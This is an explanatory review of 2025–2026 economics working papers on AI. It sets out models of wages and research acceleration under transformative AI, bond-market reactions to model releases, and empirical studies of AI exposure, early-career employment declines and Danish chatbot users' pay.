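# NBER working papers on AI in 2025: small labor effects and existential risk

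## The NBER series and its agenda for transformative AI

The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) is a private, nonprofit organization of economists in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The American public knows it mostly for dating recessions, but economists know it for its working papers, a numbered series in which affiliated researchers circulate results before journal review. In 2025, many of these papers dealt with artificial intelligence. Some economists measured existing AI's effects on jobs and pay and found them small. Others assumed a far more capable AI and worked out how it would affect wages and growth. One of them, Charles Jones, calculated how much to spend on preventing such AI from causing human extinction.

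NBER working papers are issued without peer review, and authors can revise the data, the conclusions and even the title while the paper's number stays the same. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) first circulated in July 2025 as "Pricing Transformative AI". The September 2025 version examined bond yields around 15 releases of AI models, and by July 2026 the sample had grown to 30 releases. Figures cited from these papers therefore need the date of the version they came from.

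### Tasks, exposure and adoption

The labor papers share a few terms. A task is a piece of work within a job, such as reconciling accounts, answering suppliers or preparing tax forms in a bookkeeper's job. Economists analyze tasks because a machine rarely takes over a whole job at once. Exposure measures how far AI could do or assist with a job's tasks, whether or not anyone in that job uses it. Adoption means that a worker uses AI, or that an employer encourages its use or provides the tools. For example, a bookkeeper who obeys their firm's ban on chatbots has high exposure but no adoption.

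Researchers often use difference-in-differences to estimate an effect on pay from either of these. The method compares the change over time in one group with the change in a similar group that was not subject to the same influence. Suppose monthly pay rises from $4,000 to $4,200 at firms that hand out a chatbot, and from $3,900 to $4,080 at similar firms that do not. The increases are $200 and $180, so the estimated effect of the chatbot is $20 a month. This works only if pay in both groups would have risen by the same amount without the chatbot. Nobody can observe that, so researchers usually check whether pay in the two groups moved together beforehand.

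### The agenda and the Stanford volume

In *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (working paper 34256), Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025), economists at Stanford, Virginia and Toronto, set out what their profession should study before very powerful AI arrives. A version has since appeared in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine. According to the technology blogger Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the three economists call AI transformative if it raises the growth of total factor productivity to at least three to five times its historical average. Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital. The definition depends on economic results, so a highly capable system that no firm managed to use would not qualify.

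This threshold is high. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, puts productivity growth since the Industrial Revolution at 1.8% a year. Growth three to five times faster would be 5.4% to 9% a year, doubling productivity every 8 to 13 years instead of every 39. The economists involved do not all use the same threshold. Jones uses a tenfold acceleration, which the editors of the later conference volume suggested to him.

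The agenda lists nine challenges. Growth and innovation both concern how fast output can rise and what would hold it back. Income distribution, the concentration of decision-making power and geoeconomics (the use of economic strength between states) all concern who ends up with the money and the control. Output statistics poorly capture three others: the quality of information, the safety of AI systems, and people's sense of purpose if machines do the work. The transition affects all of these because institutions adjust more slowly than software. The Japanese economics blogger himaginary (2025) copied out all 21 questions under the nine headings in *転換的なAIの経済学のための研究計画*. Charles Jones tries to answer one of them with a number: how to balance the economic benefits against catastrophic and existential risks.

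The same three economists organized a conference at Stanford on September 18 and 19, 2025, with funding from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Microsoft, according to the NBER. Brynjolfsson opened it by asking the authors to suspend disbelief and assume that the technology exists. He described it as a "country of geniuses in a data center", a phrase from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, for millions of systems as good as the best human minds and 10 to 100 times faster. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek reprint these instructions in *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*. The chapters therefore describe what would follow if such AI arrived, and provide no evidence on whether or when it will.

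The resulting volume contains sixteen analyses in five parts, covering basic theory, markets, labor, information and policy. Most are theoretical. An exception is Manning and Aguirre's study of which American workers could cope with losing their jobs to AI. In keeping with NBER guidelines, the volume offers policy frameworks but no policy recommendations. Korinek and Lockwood, for instance, can derive a formula for the best tax on autonomous AI systems but cannot recommend its adoption.

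### Restrepo: wages when computers can do everything

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo 2025) considers an extreme case of transformative AI, an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI). Pascual Restrepo defines AGI as the knowledge of how to turn computing power, or "compute", into any kind of valuable work. He is an economist at Yale and discloses that he has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.

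In the model, Restrepo assumes that a finite amount of compute will eventually be enough to do each kind of work people do, and that total compute grows without limit. People may still keep some tasks forever, because the compute needed to automate them is worth more elsewhere. Restrepo also makes two standard assumptions: doubling every input doubles output ("constant returns to scale"), and competitive markets pay each input what its last unit adds.

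He then divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work must keep expanding for output to keep expanding; otherwise its price rises without limit. His candidates include food, shelter, energy, logistics and science. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed amount while the economy grows, without its price rising indefinitely. He suggests crafts, hospitality, design, customer support and possibly academic economics.

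All bottleneck work is eventually automated, at least in part. If only people did one kind of bottleneck work, it would grow more slowly than everything else, because the number of people is fixed while compute keeps growing. Its price would then rise until using compute for it became profitable. People might keep doing this work alongside machines, but from then on the value of their work would depend on the machines.

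In an invented example, replacing a technician for a year takes 1,000 units of compute, and one more unit of compute, used anywhere in the economy, adds $60 of output. The technician's wage settles at $60,000. If it were higher, employers would buy compute instead. If it were lower, they would compete for technicians, because each one frees compute worth more than the wage. Supplementary jobs that stay entirely human pay less than this ceiling, since a wage at the ceiling would make automation worthwhile. Perhaps the least intuitive result in the chapter is that workers can't escape the ceiling by taking jobs that only humans do, because those jobs stay human only as long as people do them more cheaply than compute could.

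Labor's falling share of income is then simple division. In the case where all work is a bottleneck, output is proportional to compute plus human work, with the human work measured in the compute it replaces. Let human work be worth 100 units. With 100 units of compute, labor gets half of all income. With 900 units it gets 10%, and with 9,900 it gets 1%. Total wages are the same throughout. (The editors' introduction says at one point that labor income approaches zero. In Restrepo's model only its share does.)

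Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second for a human brain, about 10^21 for all the world's computers today, and perhaps 10^54 for computers in the very long run. By these estimates, existing computers match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains, and compute would have to grow at least 80,000-fold to match eight billion. The comparison is crude, because software may need far less computation than a brain for a task such as bookkeeping. Still, today's workers may not live to see the zero that the model reaches in the long run.

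Restrepo is more optimistic about the level of wages. He shows that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. If a representative 1% of the workforce moved to a zone without AI and worked as people did before AGI, they would produce 1% of the old economy's output, given constant returns. In the model, all of that output went to wages. The rest of the economy would lose what those workers were adding, which is 1% of the current wage bill. Competitive markets already allocate work to maximize output, so the move cannot raise total output. The current wage bill must therefore be at least as large as the old one.

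The proof depends on the assumption that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. People in the zone also need land and energy, and they cannot live as before if data centers bid up the price of both. Restrepo concedes this, but answers that AGI would help expand the supply of such resources, and that wages plus the income from land and other scarce factors would rise in any case. That total could rise without helping people who own no land.

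In *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), Restrepo's discussants at the conference, consider the gain to workers "much less assured". They point out that his proof compares the AGI economy with one that has no automation, whereas the actual transition starts from an economy that is already partly automated. Restrepo's own account of the transition allows for wage losses. If a shortage of compute slows automation, total wages rise smoothly, though particular skills lose ground for a while as their tasks are automated. If a shortage of algorithms slows it, each breakthrough takes effect at once, and total wages can jump up or down. In that case, workers whose last remaining task is automated always take a pay cut, because they lose the premium they earned from being scarce.

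Thompson and colleagues also doubt Restrepo's assumption that compute will keep growing on schedule. Yearly gains in microprocessor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018. Better algorithms can make up for slower progress in chips. For language models, they were equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in compute between 2014 and 2023, but algorithms have theoretical limits too. The headline result depends on compute growth, because labor's share would stop falling if compute stopped growing.

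### Benjamin Jones: the work that AI cannot speed up

Restrepo's long run begins once no bottlenecks remain. Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, studies research and development before that point.

If a project takes ten weeks and AI makes nine weeks of the work instantaneous, the project still takes one week. That is ten times faster, and further improvements in how AI handles the other nine weeks' work cannot speed it up any more. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and Jones treats it as one case of a more general principle.

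In his model, a research field consists of many tasks, and the speed of progress is a kind of average of how well each one goes. The type of average determines how much weak tasks slow progress. With an ordinary average, excellent results on one task can make up for failure at another, but with a harmonic average, as in Amdahl's law, the weakest tasks matter most. If two inputs both equal 1 and one rises to infinity, their harmonic average rises only to 2.

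Jones does depart from the ten-week sum in one important way. The sum keeps the effort on the last week as it was, while Jones lets a laboratory move its budget to whatever AI has not sped up. He starts from laboratories that spend a third of their money on machines and other non-labor inputs and two-thirds on people. Now let AI take over 90% of the human tasks, and let all machines become infinitely productive. The tasks still in human hands used to take one-fifteenth of the budget and, with a harmonic average, one-fifteenth of the time. Everything else now takes no time, which makes progress 15 times faster. The remaining tasks also get the whole budget, 15 times what they had, which makes it 15 times faster again. The ceiling is 15 × 15, or 225. The same calculation gives the other ceilings:

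| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | Former budget share of the tasks left to people | Greatest possible acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2/3 | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 1/2 | 4 times |
| 50% | 1/3 | 9 times |
| 90% | 1/15 | 225 times |

The second factor of 15 is somewhat doubtful because it assumes that money can speed up the remaining work. Fifteen times as many technicians might well process fifteen times as many samples, but they cannot shorten a drug trial that has to follow patients for two years. Where the remaining work consists of waiting, the simple ten-week figure is the better guide.

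Either way, the share of research tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. With a harmonic average, AI must take over about half of all human research tasks before a tenfold acceleration becomes possible. Jones therefore expects progress to vary widely between fields. Superintelligence could enormously speed up pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all of the work is thinking. Drug development and particle physics may speed up only modestly because they depend on experiments. Slow fields would then hold back growth in the whole economy, because the same kind of averaging applies across fields.

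To support the claim that research works like a harmonic average, Jones relies on his earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated the strength of bottlenecks in hundreds of fields and put the median close to the harmonic case. That study used differences between human team members, though, not between machines. Jones also points out that his computer does in a minute a matrix calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. This is a good argument about tools that do one thing, but it is weaker for a machine that can move on to the next bottleneck, which is why the share of tasks matters so much in his model. If that share reaches 100%, the ceiling disappears and the result looks much more like Restrepo's.

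Even a modest acceleration in growth would matter a great deal. Jones estimates that if growth were 2.6% a year instead of 1.8%, living standards in 150 years would be 50 times what they are today.

### What bond investors made of new models

Andrews and Farboodi used US government bond yields to test whether investors expect any of this. In standard theory, investors who expect to be far richer, or dead, have less reason to save, so interest rates should rise. Yields fell instead. In the September 2025 version, the median decline around 15 AI model releases in 2023 and 2024 was more than 0.1 percentage points for most maturities, and yields were still lower 15 trading days later. The July 2026 revision covers 30 releases and finds average declines of that size at some maturities, lasting about six weeks. The declines were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website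 Metaculus expected general AI sooner. On the simplest reading, investors came to expect slower consumption growth or thought an extreme outcome less likely. Bond yields cannot distinguish extinction from limitless abundance, because a bond is worthless to its owner in both. But it would be odd for good news about AI to make investors expect slower growth, and other explanations also fit. The gains may go to wealthy households that save much of their income and bid up safe assets, or investors may expect AI to improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. Any explanation must also account for the results of a follow-up by Björkegren, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025). By Andrews and Farboodi's account, it found that yields fell around releases of models whose developers keep the weights private and rose around releases of models that anyone can download.

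## Studies that compare jobs by their exposure to AI

To find out how existing AI has affected employment, economists usually rank jobs by their exposure to AI and check whether the exposed ones have grown more slowly. The most detailed study of this kind in the NBER series is *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (working paper 33509), by four economists at Yale, Northwestern and MIT (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025). They circulated it in February 2025 and revised it in September. The figures here come from the revision unless marked otherwise.

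### Measuring exposure from résumés

Hampole and colleagues started with LinkedIn profiles in which employees describe the AI tools they build for their own firms. One JPMorgan employee, for example, lists forecasting models for risk and fraud in car, card and home lending. The researchers used a language model to turn these descriptions into short statements of what the AI does, which gave them more than a million statements from about 500,000 positions. They then scored how close each statement was in meaning to each of roughly 20,000 tasks in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what occupations involve. They counted a statement and a task as a match if their score was in the top 5% of all pairs.

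A task's exposure at a given firm is the share of the firm's AI uses that match the task, scaled up for firms with more uses. The measure therefore already includes AI adoption, and an accountant at a firm with no AI projects has zero exposure. Accountants at Walmart and JPMorgan can also have different exposures, whereas most other measures give every accountant in the country the same exposure.

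A match in meaning does not show whether AI replaces the worker or helps them, so Hampole and colleagues looked at job advertisements. Where a task's exposure was one standard deviation higher, the firm's demand for the related skills fell by about 2% over five years, relative to other tasks in the same job. (The February version put the fall at 4.5%.) They therefore treat matches as cases where AI replaces the worker.

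### University ties as an instrument

Firms that adopt AI are larger and more productive than others, and large firms tend to grow slowly anyway. Comparing adopters with non-adopters would mix up these differences with the effect of AI. The economists therefore needed an instrument, something that made AI cheaper for some firms for reasons unrelated to their prospects.

The economists use the universities from which firms have traditionally recruited. State Street and BNY Mellon are similar financial firms, but State Street hires mostly in New England and BNY Mellon in Pennsylvania, New York and New Jersey. If State Street's usual universities later produce more AI specialists, State Street can adopt AI more cheaply without having foreseen the change. For each firm, the economists combine its hiring pattern in 2005–2009 with the share of each university's graduates who went on to do AI work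 at other firms.

This works only if the old hiring ties affect a firm's later growth through AI alone. They might not, since a university strong in AI probably also produces good engineers and managers. Hampole and colleagues therefore drop the 50 universities with the most graduates in AI, including Stanford, MIT and most of the Ivy League, along with the 50 firms that employ the most AI workers and all high-tech industries. The effects shrink only slightly. The February version also reached nearly the same estimates using a different instrument, based on which employers a firm tends to poach staff from.

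### Average exposure and concentration

In their model, a firm's demand for an occupation falls as the average exposure of its tasks to AI rises. For a given average, demand rises with concentration, which is the variance of exposure across those tasks.

Take two invented jobs at a firm with ten AI uses. Each job has five equally important tasks.

| Job | Exposure of the five tasks | Average | Concentration |
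|---|---|---|---|
| Call-center agent | 10%, 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Analyst | 50%, 0%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 10% | 0.04 |

The analyst's figure is the average squared distance from 10%. One task is 0.4 away and four are 0.1 away, so the figure is (0.16 + 4 × 0.01) / 5 = 0.04. Suppose the analyst's exposed task is filing expense reports. Once software does most of it, the analyst can spend those hours on the other four tasks, and the firm gets more analysis for the same salary. The agent has no unexposed task to move to. In the model, the firm would cut agents first and might hire more analysts.

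Within a firm, an occupation with average AI exposure one standard deviation higher is estimated to lose about 14.5% of its employment share over five years. Exposure that is one standard deviation more concentrated in a few tasks adds about 7.5%, so an occupation one standard deviation higher on both would lose about 7%. The two tend to rise together, so concentration partly offsets the loss in many exposed jobs.

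The offsetting gain from concentration is less certain than the loss from average exposure, because its estimate depends much more on the instrument. Without the instrument, higher average exposure reduces employment by 5.7% to 8.7%, but concentration raises it by only 1.3% to 1.9%. Hampole and colleagues attribute this to measurement error, which is plausible, since many firms have only a handful of AI uses from which to calculate a variance.

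The other offset is growth at firms that adopt AI. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI adoption raises a firm's employment by 6.8 percentage points over five years and its revenue by 9.7. Well-paid jobs are the most exposed, but they are also common at the firms that adopt AI and expand. Within firms, highly exposed jobs lose about 3% relative to the least exposed. Once firm growth is included, the loss turns into a slight gain, and the net effect is close to zero across the middle 60% of the pay scale. Cooks and servers have little exposure to AI in their tasks, but they do worse than financial staff (−4.6% against −2.2%) because restaurants rarely adopt AI and grow more slowly than firms that do.

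Hampole and colleagues conclude that the overall employment effects are modest, but their evidence shows only that AI moved few jobs between occupations. They compare jobs with one another in the same year, which leaves out any effect AI had on all jobs at once, and the gains and losses across occupations sum to zero by construction. If adopting firms grew by taking customers from their rivals, total employment could have risen or fallen.

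The employment estimates also cover only older AI. The data end in 2023 and employment is measured five years after exposure, so the exposure dates from 2018 at the latest, four years before ChatGPT. The occupation estimates exclude computer jobs because many of those workers build or maintain the AI. The economists expect the same forces to apply to generative AI but caution that it exposes different tasks.

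### Who could cope with losing a job

Exposure also leaves out what would happen to workers who did lose their jobs. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, rank 356 US occupations by "adaptive capacity", their term for how well workers could manage a forced move. Both are at GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance. Their index gives equal weight to four things:

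- the typical worker's liquid wealth, which excludes homes, businesses and cars and subtracts unsecured debt;
- how closely the job's skills match those of other occupations, with growing occupations counting for more;
- how densely packed with jobs the places are where these workers live;
- the share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score.

They compare this capacity with a common measure of exposure to language models. On average, exposed workers have higher capacity than others. Of the 37.1 million people in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million work in occupations with above-median capacity, such as marketing managers and web designers. Another 6.1 million of them, or 4.2% of all workers covered, are in the bottom quarter for capacity. Agrawal and colleagues give 7.2 million for this group in the volume's introduction, but the January 2026 version of the paper and Manning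 and Aguirre's NBER abstract both give 6.1 million.

Ten occupations make up the 6.1 million, and general office clerks (2.5 million) and secretaries (1.7 million) account for more than two-thirds. The total depends heavily on the cutoff, because the country's 965,000 receptionists are just above it, at the 30th percentile of capacity. College towns and state capitals have the highest shares of these workers because universities and governments employ many clerks.

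Papanikolaou, who co-wrote the résumé study, discussed the index at the Stanford conference. In *Discussion of “AI Exposure and the Adaptive Capacity of Workers”* (2025), he would rather weight its four components by evidence on who recovers from job loss. He also warns that growing demand for an occupation does not protect the people already in it. In his earlier work on US earnings between 1980 and 2010, technologies that raised demand for an occupation modestly lowered the pay of workers already in it, especially older and better-paid ones, while newcomers gained.

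### The payroll study of young workers

Newcomers seem to be the ones losing out from generative AI. The main US evidence is *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), a Stanford paper outside the NBER series. (Erik Brynjolfsson also co-edited the NBER volume.) *Canaries in the Coal Mine* uses records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, to follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms.

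Successive versions reported that workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed jobs had fallen behind by 13% (August 2025), 16% (November 2025) and 19% (August 2026). The 19% does not belong to the same series as the first two figures, which are regression estimates that remove shocks to individual firms. The regression compares jobs inside the same firm, so if a struggling software company stops hiring altogether, the resulting shortage of young programmers there is not counted as an effect of AI.

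The 19% gap in *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) is a raw figure with no such adjustment. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. For every 100 young workers in each group at the start, there are now 89 in the exposed jobs and 110 in the others, and 89 is 19% less than 110. Calculated the same way, the gap was 15% in data to July 2025.

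The firm-adjusted estimates have not held up as well. For the latest version, the economists improved how they match job titles to occupations and filled in missing occupation codes. Under the August 2025 sample rules, the decline in the most exposed fifth of occupations is now about 5%, compared with about 11% in the original release, and a gap of 5% could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). The decline in the next fifth is about 12%, up from 10%. The phrase "widened steadily" describes the raw gap, which is not adjusted for firm.

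Several details fit an AI explanation. Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. Firms are hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The declines are steepest in occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude to hand over tasks, and absent where they mostly use it to assist their own work. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no widespread job losses. Total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample, and base pay has barely diverged.

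### Did the decline begin before ChatGPT?

The hardest objection to answer is about timing. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Sabet and colleagues, 2026) used unemployment insurance records to track the risk of unemployment in broad occupational groups. In the most exposed groups, the risk began rising in early 2022, well before ChatGPT's launch that November, and then leveled off. If ChatGPT had been raising the risk, it should have risen faster after the launch. But people generally need a work history to claim unemployment insurance, so these records would miss a graduate whom nobody hired. The payroll study finds the damage in reduced hiring, so both sets of findings could be right.

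Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, also object to the timing. They are economists at Google, which has a commercial interest in the answer. They suggest interest rates, which started to climb in March 2022, as an alternative explanation. Fortune (2026) lists other possible causes, including overhiring by technology firms, remote work and a general "low-hire, low-fire" job market, which is hard on anyone looking for a first job.

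In the August 2026 version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues concede that the trends diverged before ChatGPT. Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic. By mid-2020, young people's employment in them, relative to the least exposed occupations, had risen about 13 percentage points above its 2018–2019 level. It was back at that level by November 2022 and has since fallen about 17 points further. This further fall is good evidence that the decline was more than a return to normal after the pandemic, but it does not identify AI as the cause.

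They point out that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure. Adjusting for rate sensitivity leaves the gap between the most and least exposed fifths unchanged at 18 points, and the gap kept widening after rates peaked. But their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected office work. Removing technology firms or computer occupations makes little difference. Adjusting for remote work reduces the gap to 15 points, although a study by Lambert and Schindler, using online profiles and job postings, found that remote work accounted for much more.

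Education is the hardest problem. When the economists adjust for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the gap halves to 9 points. In a sample of firms that starts in 2021, the adjustment reduces the gap from 19 to 6 points, and it is no longer statistically significant. Recent graduates may be struggling for another reason, such as schooling lost to the pandemic. Or AI may replace what colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. The economists treat the adjusted and unadjusted estimates as a range.

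The decline may also be smaller nationally than at ADP's clients, which tend to be large firms. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which is within the margin of error. In professional, information and financial services, both sources show a gap of more than 20 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that a revision to the population estimates behind the survey's 2024 weights may explain part of the overall difference between the sources. Without weights, the survey's gap is about 5 points.

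### What exposure can show about cause

Occupations exposed to AI also share other traits. They are mostly desk jobs for graduates, many can be done from home, and they boomed during the pandemic. In the least exposed fifth of occupations, none has more than 35% college graduates. Comparing occupations by exposure therefore also means comparing graduates with everyone else, and more months of payroll data will not separate the two. For this reason, Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive, not causal.

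The employment gap between an exposed group and a comparison group also overstates the number of jobs lost. When a young person who would have joined a call center becomes an electrician instead, the exposed group shrinks and the comparison group grows, so the gap counts that person twice. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the payroll sample fell by only 1.9%.

Exposure studies are better at ruling out claims about AI's effects than at confirming them. If AI were already displacing office workers of all ages, employment of 45-year-olds in exposed occupations should be falling too, but in the payroll data it is growing.

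Exposure is also only a rough guide to adoption. Manning and Aguirre cite a correlation of about 0.67 between predicted exposure and actual use, which leaves more than half of the variation in use unexplained. To partly address this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues grouped states by how much their residents use Claude. Employment of the most exposed young workers fell most, by about 19%, in the states with the heaviest use. But those states differ from the others in many ways, and ADP's records omit the names of firms, so the economists cannot tell which employers adopted AI. Researchers in Denmark can identify those employers, and they have tested whether firms that adopted chatbots are hiring fewer young people.

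## Danish surveys linked to pay records

Anders Humlum of the University of Chicago and Emilie Vestergaard of the University of Copenhagen asked Danish workers whether they used chatbots and whether their employers encouraged it, then matched the answers to official pay records. Their study is NBER working paper 33777, first circulated in May 2025 as *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025). The NBER now lists it as *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. In the March 2026 version, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) still find no effect on average pay or hours, but they give more emphasis to how chatbots are changing the work.

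### The survey and the records

In late 2023 and again in late 2024, Statistics Denmark invited 115,000 people in 11 occupations to take part. They worked in teaching, journalism, law, accounting, financial advice, marketing, HR, office administration, customer support, IT support and software development. Chatbots can save time on at least one typical task in each occupation, so effects on pay and jobs should appear there early. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces completed the 2024 survey, which supplies most of the results. (Humlum and Vestergaard give the same round figure for 2023, but their sample table adds up to about 20,700 complete responses.)

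Only about 22% of those invited in 2024 completed the survey, and AI enthusiasts might have been more likely to respond. To check, the economists entered everyone who finished into a lottery and randomly varied the prize from 1,000 to 10,000 kroner. Bigger prizes drew more respondents, but chatbot use among respondents stayed about the same.

The Danish tax authorities record every employee's pay, hours and occupation each month. These records also cover the respondents' colleagues, including those who have since left, so Humlum and Vestergaard can follow whole workplaces. The survey adds information on who uses chatbots and what their employers think of it. About 43% of respondents said their employer encouraged chatbots, 21% said it allowed them without encouraging them, and 6% said it banned them. Where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, 41% of workers had used one at work and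 7% used one daily. Where employers encouraged use, supplied a company chatbot and offered training, the figures were 93% and 28%.

### A pay gap older than ChatGPT

Humlum and Vestergaard compared chatbot users with non-users of the same occupation, age, gender and experience whose employers did not encourage chatbots. Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9% more, and other users about 4% more. Pay records from before ChatGPT show that the same people already earned more by about as much. Without those records, the survey might suggest that chatbots raise pay.

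The pay gap between workers who use chatbots and those who don't has barely changed since ChatGPT came out, so the difference-in-differences estimate of a chatbot's effect on pay is close to zero. Earlier studies also found that users of a tool earned more, though the tool may not have been the cause. In 1993 Alan Krueger found that people who used computers at work earned more, and four years later John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke found a similar premium for people who used pencils.

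Users' pay was growing slightly faster than non-users' before ChatGPT was released. Humlum and Vestergaard can rule out average effects on pay above 2% if they subtract this earlier trend, and above 3% if they don't. The 2% bound assumes that the trend would have continued.

| | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Pay records end in | June 2024 | December 2024 |
| Average effects on pay ruled out | Above 1% | Above 2% |
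| Users compared with | All non-users | Non-users whose employers do not encourage chatbots |
| Workplaces compared by | Share of workers using chatbots | Whether the employer encourages chatbots |

The newer version has a looser bound despite having more data, probably because Humlum and Vestergaard now estimate 2023 and 2024 separately and use a smaller comparison group. The estimates are still centered on zero, so the looser bound is not a sign that an effect is emerging.

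### From saved time to pay

In the May 2025 version, Humlum and Vestergaard estimated that users saved an average of 2.8% of their working hours, based on how often they reported using chatbots and how much time they reported saving on those days. Someone who uses a chatbot once a week and saves between 15 minutes and an hour counts as saving 37.5 minutes of a 40-hour week, or 1.6%. Marketing professionals whose employers encouraged chatbot use saved 6.8%, while teachers without encouragement saved 0.6%. Controlled experiments often find productivity gains above 15%, but they tend to study work that suits chatbots. The typical Danish user uses a chatbot only every third or fourth working day.

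The survey also asked whether chatbots had changed people's pay, and by how much. When Humlum and Vestergaard compared these answers with the reported time savings, they estimated that only 3% to 7% of the gains were passed into pay. Multiplying the two figures gives the implied raise:

- 2.8% × 0.03 = 0.08%
- 2.8% × 0.07 = 0.20%

The average user would therefore earn about 0.1% to 0.2% more, or 34 to 78 kroner a month on a salary of 40,000.

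The pay records could not reveal a raise that small. They rule out the simplest competitive model, in which a worker who becomes 2.8% more productive on their own initiative earns 2.8% more, but they cannot show that unusually little of the gain reaches workers. Using Swedish data, Neele Balke and Thibaut Lamadon estimated that 26% of an individual worker's productivity gain passes into pay. At that rate, chatbots would raise pay by 0.7%, which neither version can exclude. The 3% to 7% figure comes entirely from workers' own impressions, and Humlum and Vestergaard advise caution about it.

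In the March 2026 version, 97.7% of users and 99.5% of non-users say chatbots have had no effect on their pay. Workers can only guess what they would earn if chatbots did not exist, but their answers make it unlikely that large raises for some users are offsetting large cuts for others.

Several things could explain why saving time with chatbots has not raised workers' pay. Workers may overestimate how much time they save, or employers who did not ask for chatbots may see no reason to reward their use. Some workers may accept the same pay because their job has become easier. Rigid pay scales are a weaker explanation, because chatbots have had no more effect on the pay of software developers, who mostly negotiate individually, than on that of teachers, whose salaries are set centrally.

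### New tasks

Some of the saved time goes into work that did not exist before. Where employers do nothing to promote chatbots, about 8% of users have taken on entirely new tasks because of them. Where employers promote them, the figure is about 17%. Humlum and Vestergaard sorted workers' descriptions of the new AI-related tasks into three groups. About 42% involve producing content, such as drafts and ideas. Another 35% involve checking AI output or policing its use, and 26% involve fitting chatbots into existing work, for example by writing a company policy. (The rounded shares add up to slightly more than 100%.)

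About 4% of non-users report that chatbots have created extra work for them, and the figure is 10% among teachers who have never used one. Much of the teachers' extra work is detecting and responding to students' AI use. This changes teachers' jobs, but it is hard to count as a productivity gain.

Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that employers are adapting to chatbots by rearranging tasks, which would explain why pay and hours have not changed. They compare this to earlier technologies, where firms spent years on training and reorganization before the benefits appeared. The comparison is reasonable, but pay would also be flat today if the benefits were never going to come. Roughly five in six users also report no new tasks, even where employers promote chatbots.

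The questionnaire asked workers what they expect to do if a chatbot saves them time. Humlum and Vestergaard describe the answers as actual behavior, writing that 85% of users who save time put it into other tasks, while fewer than 10% take more breaks or leisure. Expectations are weaker evidence than reports of what workers did, and few people would tell a government statistics office that they expect to take longer breaks.

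### Changing occupations

Job changes are the only outcome in the official records that is correlated with chatbot use. To measure them, Humlum and Vestergaard took the occupation each person held in December 2024 and looked back at how many hours they had worked in it. Since ChatGPT's launch, chatbot users had increased their hours in that occupation by about 4% of a full-time job relative to non-users. This is roughly equivalent to four more of every 100 users changing occupation. The correlation is strongest for people who moved into IT support and, to some extent, office work. It is absent for teachers and accountants, whose jobs require years of prior education.

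Chatbots may help people move into unfamiliar work by supplying knowledge they lack, or people who have just started an unfamiliar job may have more questions to ask a chatbot. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge both possibilities. They point out that users were no more mobile than non-users before ChatGPT, which counts against the idea that people who change jobs often are also more likely to try new tools. But the survey does not record when each person started using chatbots, so it is unclear whether the chatbot or the new job came first.

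Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for chatbot users who changed occupation than for other Danish workers. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, a summary for general readers from the Berlin research institute RFBerlin, presents this as a hint of how AI may affect earnings over time. But the comparison group is everyone employed in Denmark at both dates, most of whom stayed in the same occupation, and people often change occupation because the new job pays better. A fairer test would compare these users with people who changed occupation without using a chatbot.

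### The early-career decline in Denmark

Denmark has seen the same fall in early-career jobs that Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in US payroll data. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds has declined in several of the 11 occupations, including software development, customer support, law and marketing. Humlum and Vestergaard find that the decline is no steeper at workplaces that encourage chatbot use, where it should be steeper if firms were replacing young workers with chatbots. Their estimates rule out a change of more than a third of a percentage point in young workers' share of employment at those workplaces.

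They then calculate the largest share of the national decline that chatbots could explain. About 43% of workplaces encourage chatbots. If each had lost the full 0.33 percentage points, the national share would have fallen by 0.43 × 0.33, or about 0.14 points. It actually fell by about 0.6 points between October 2022 and December 2024, from about 8%. Chatbots would explain less than a quarter of that fall in the worst case, and the best estimate is close to zero.

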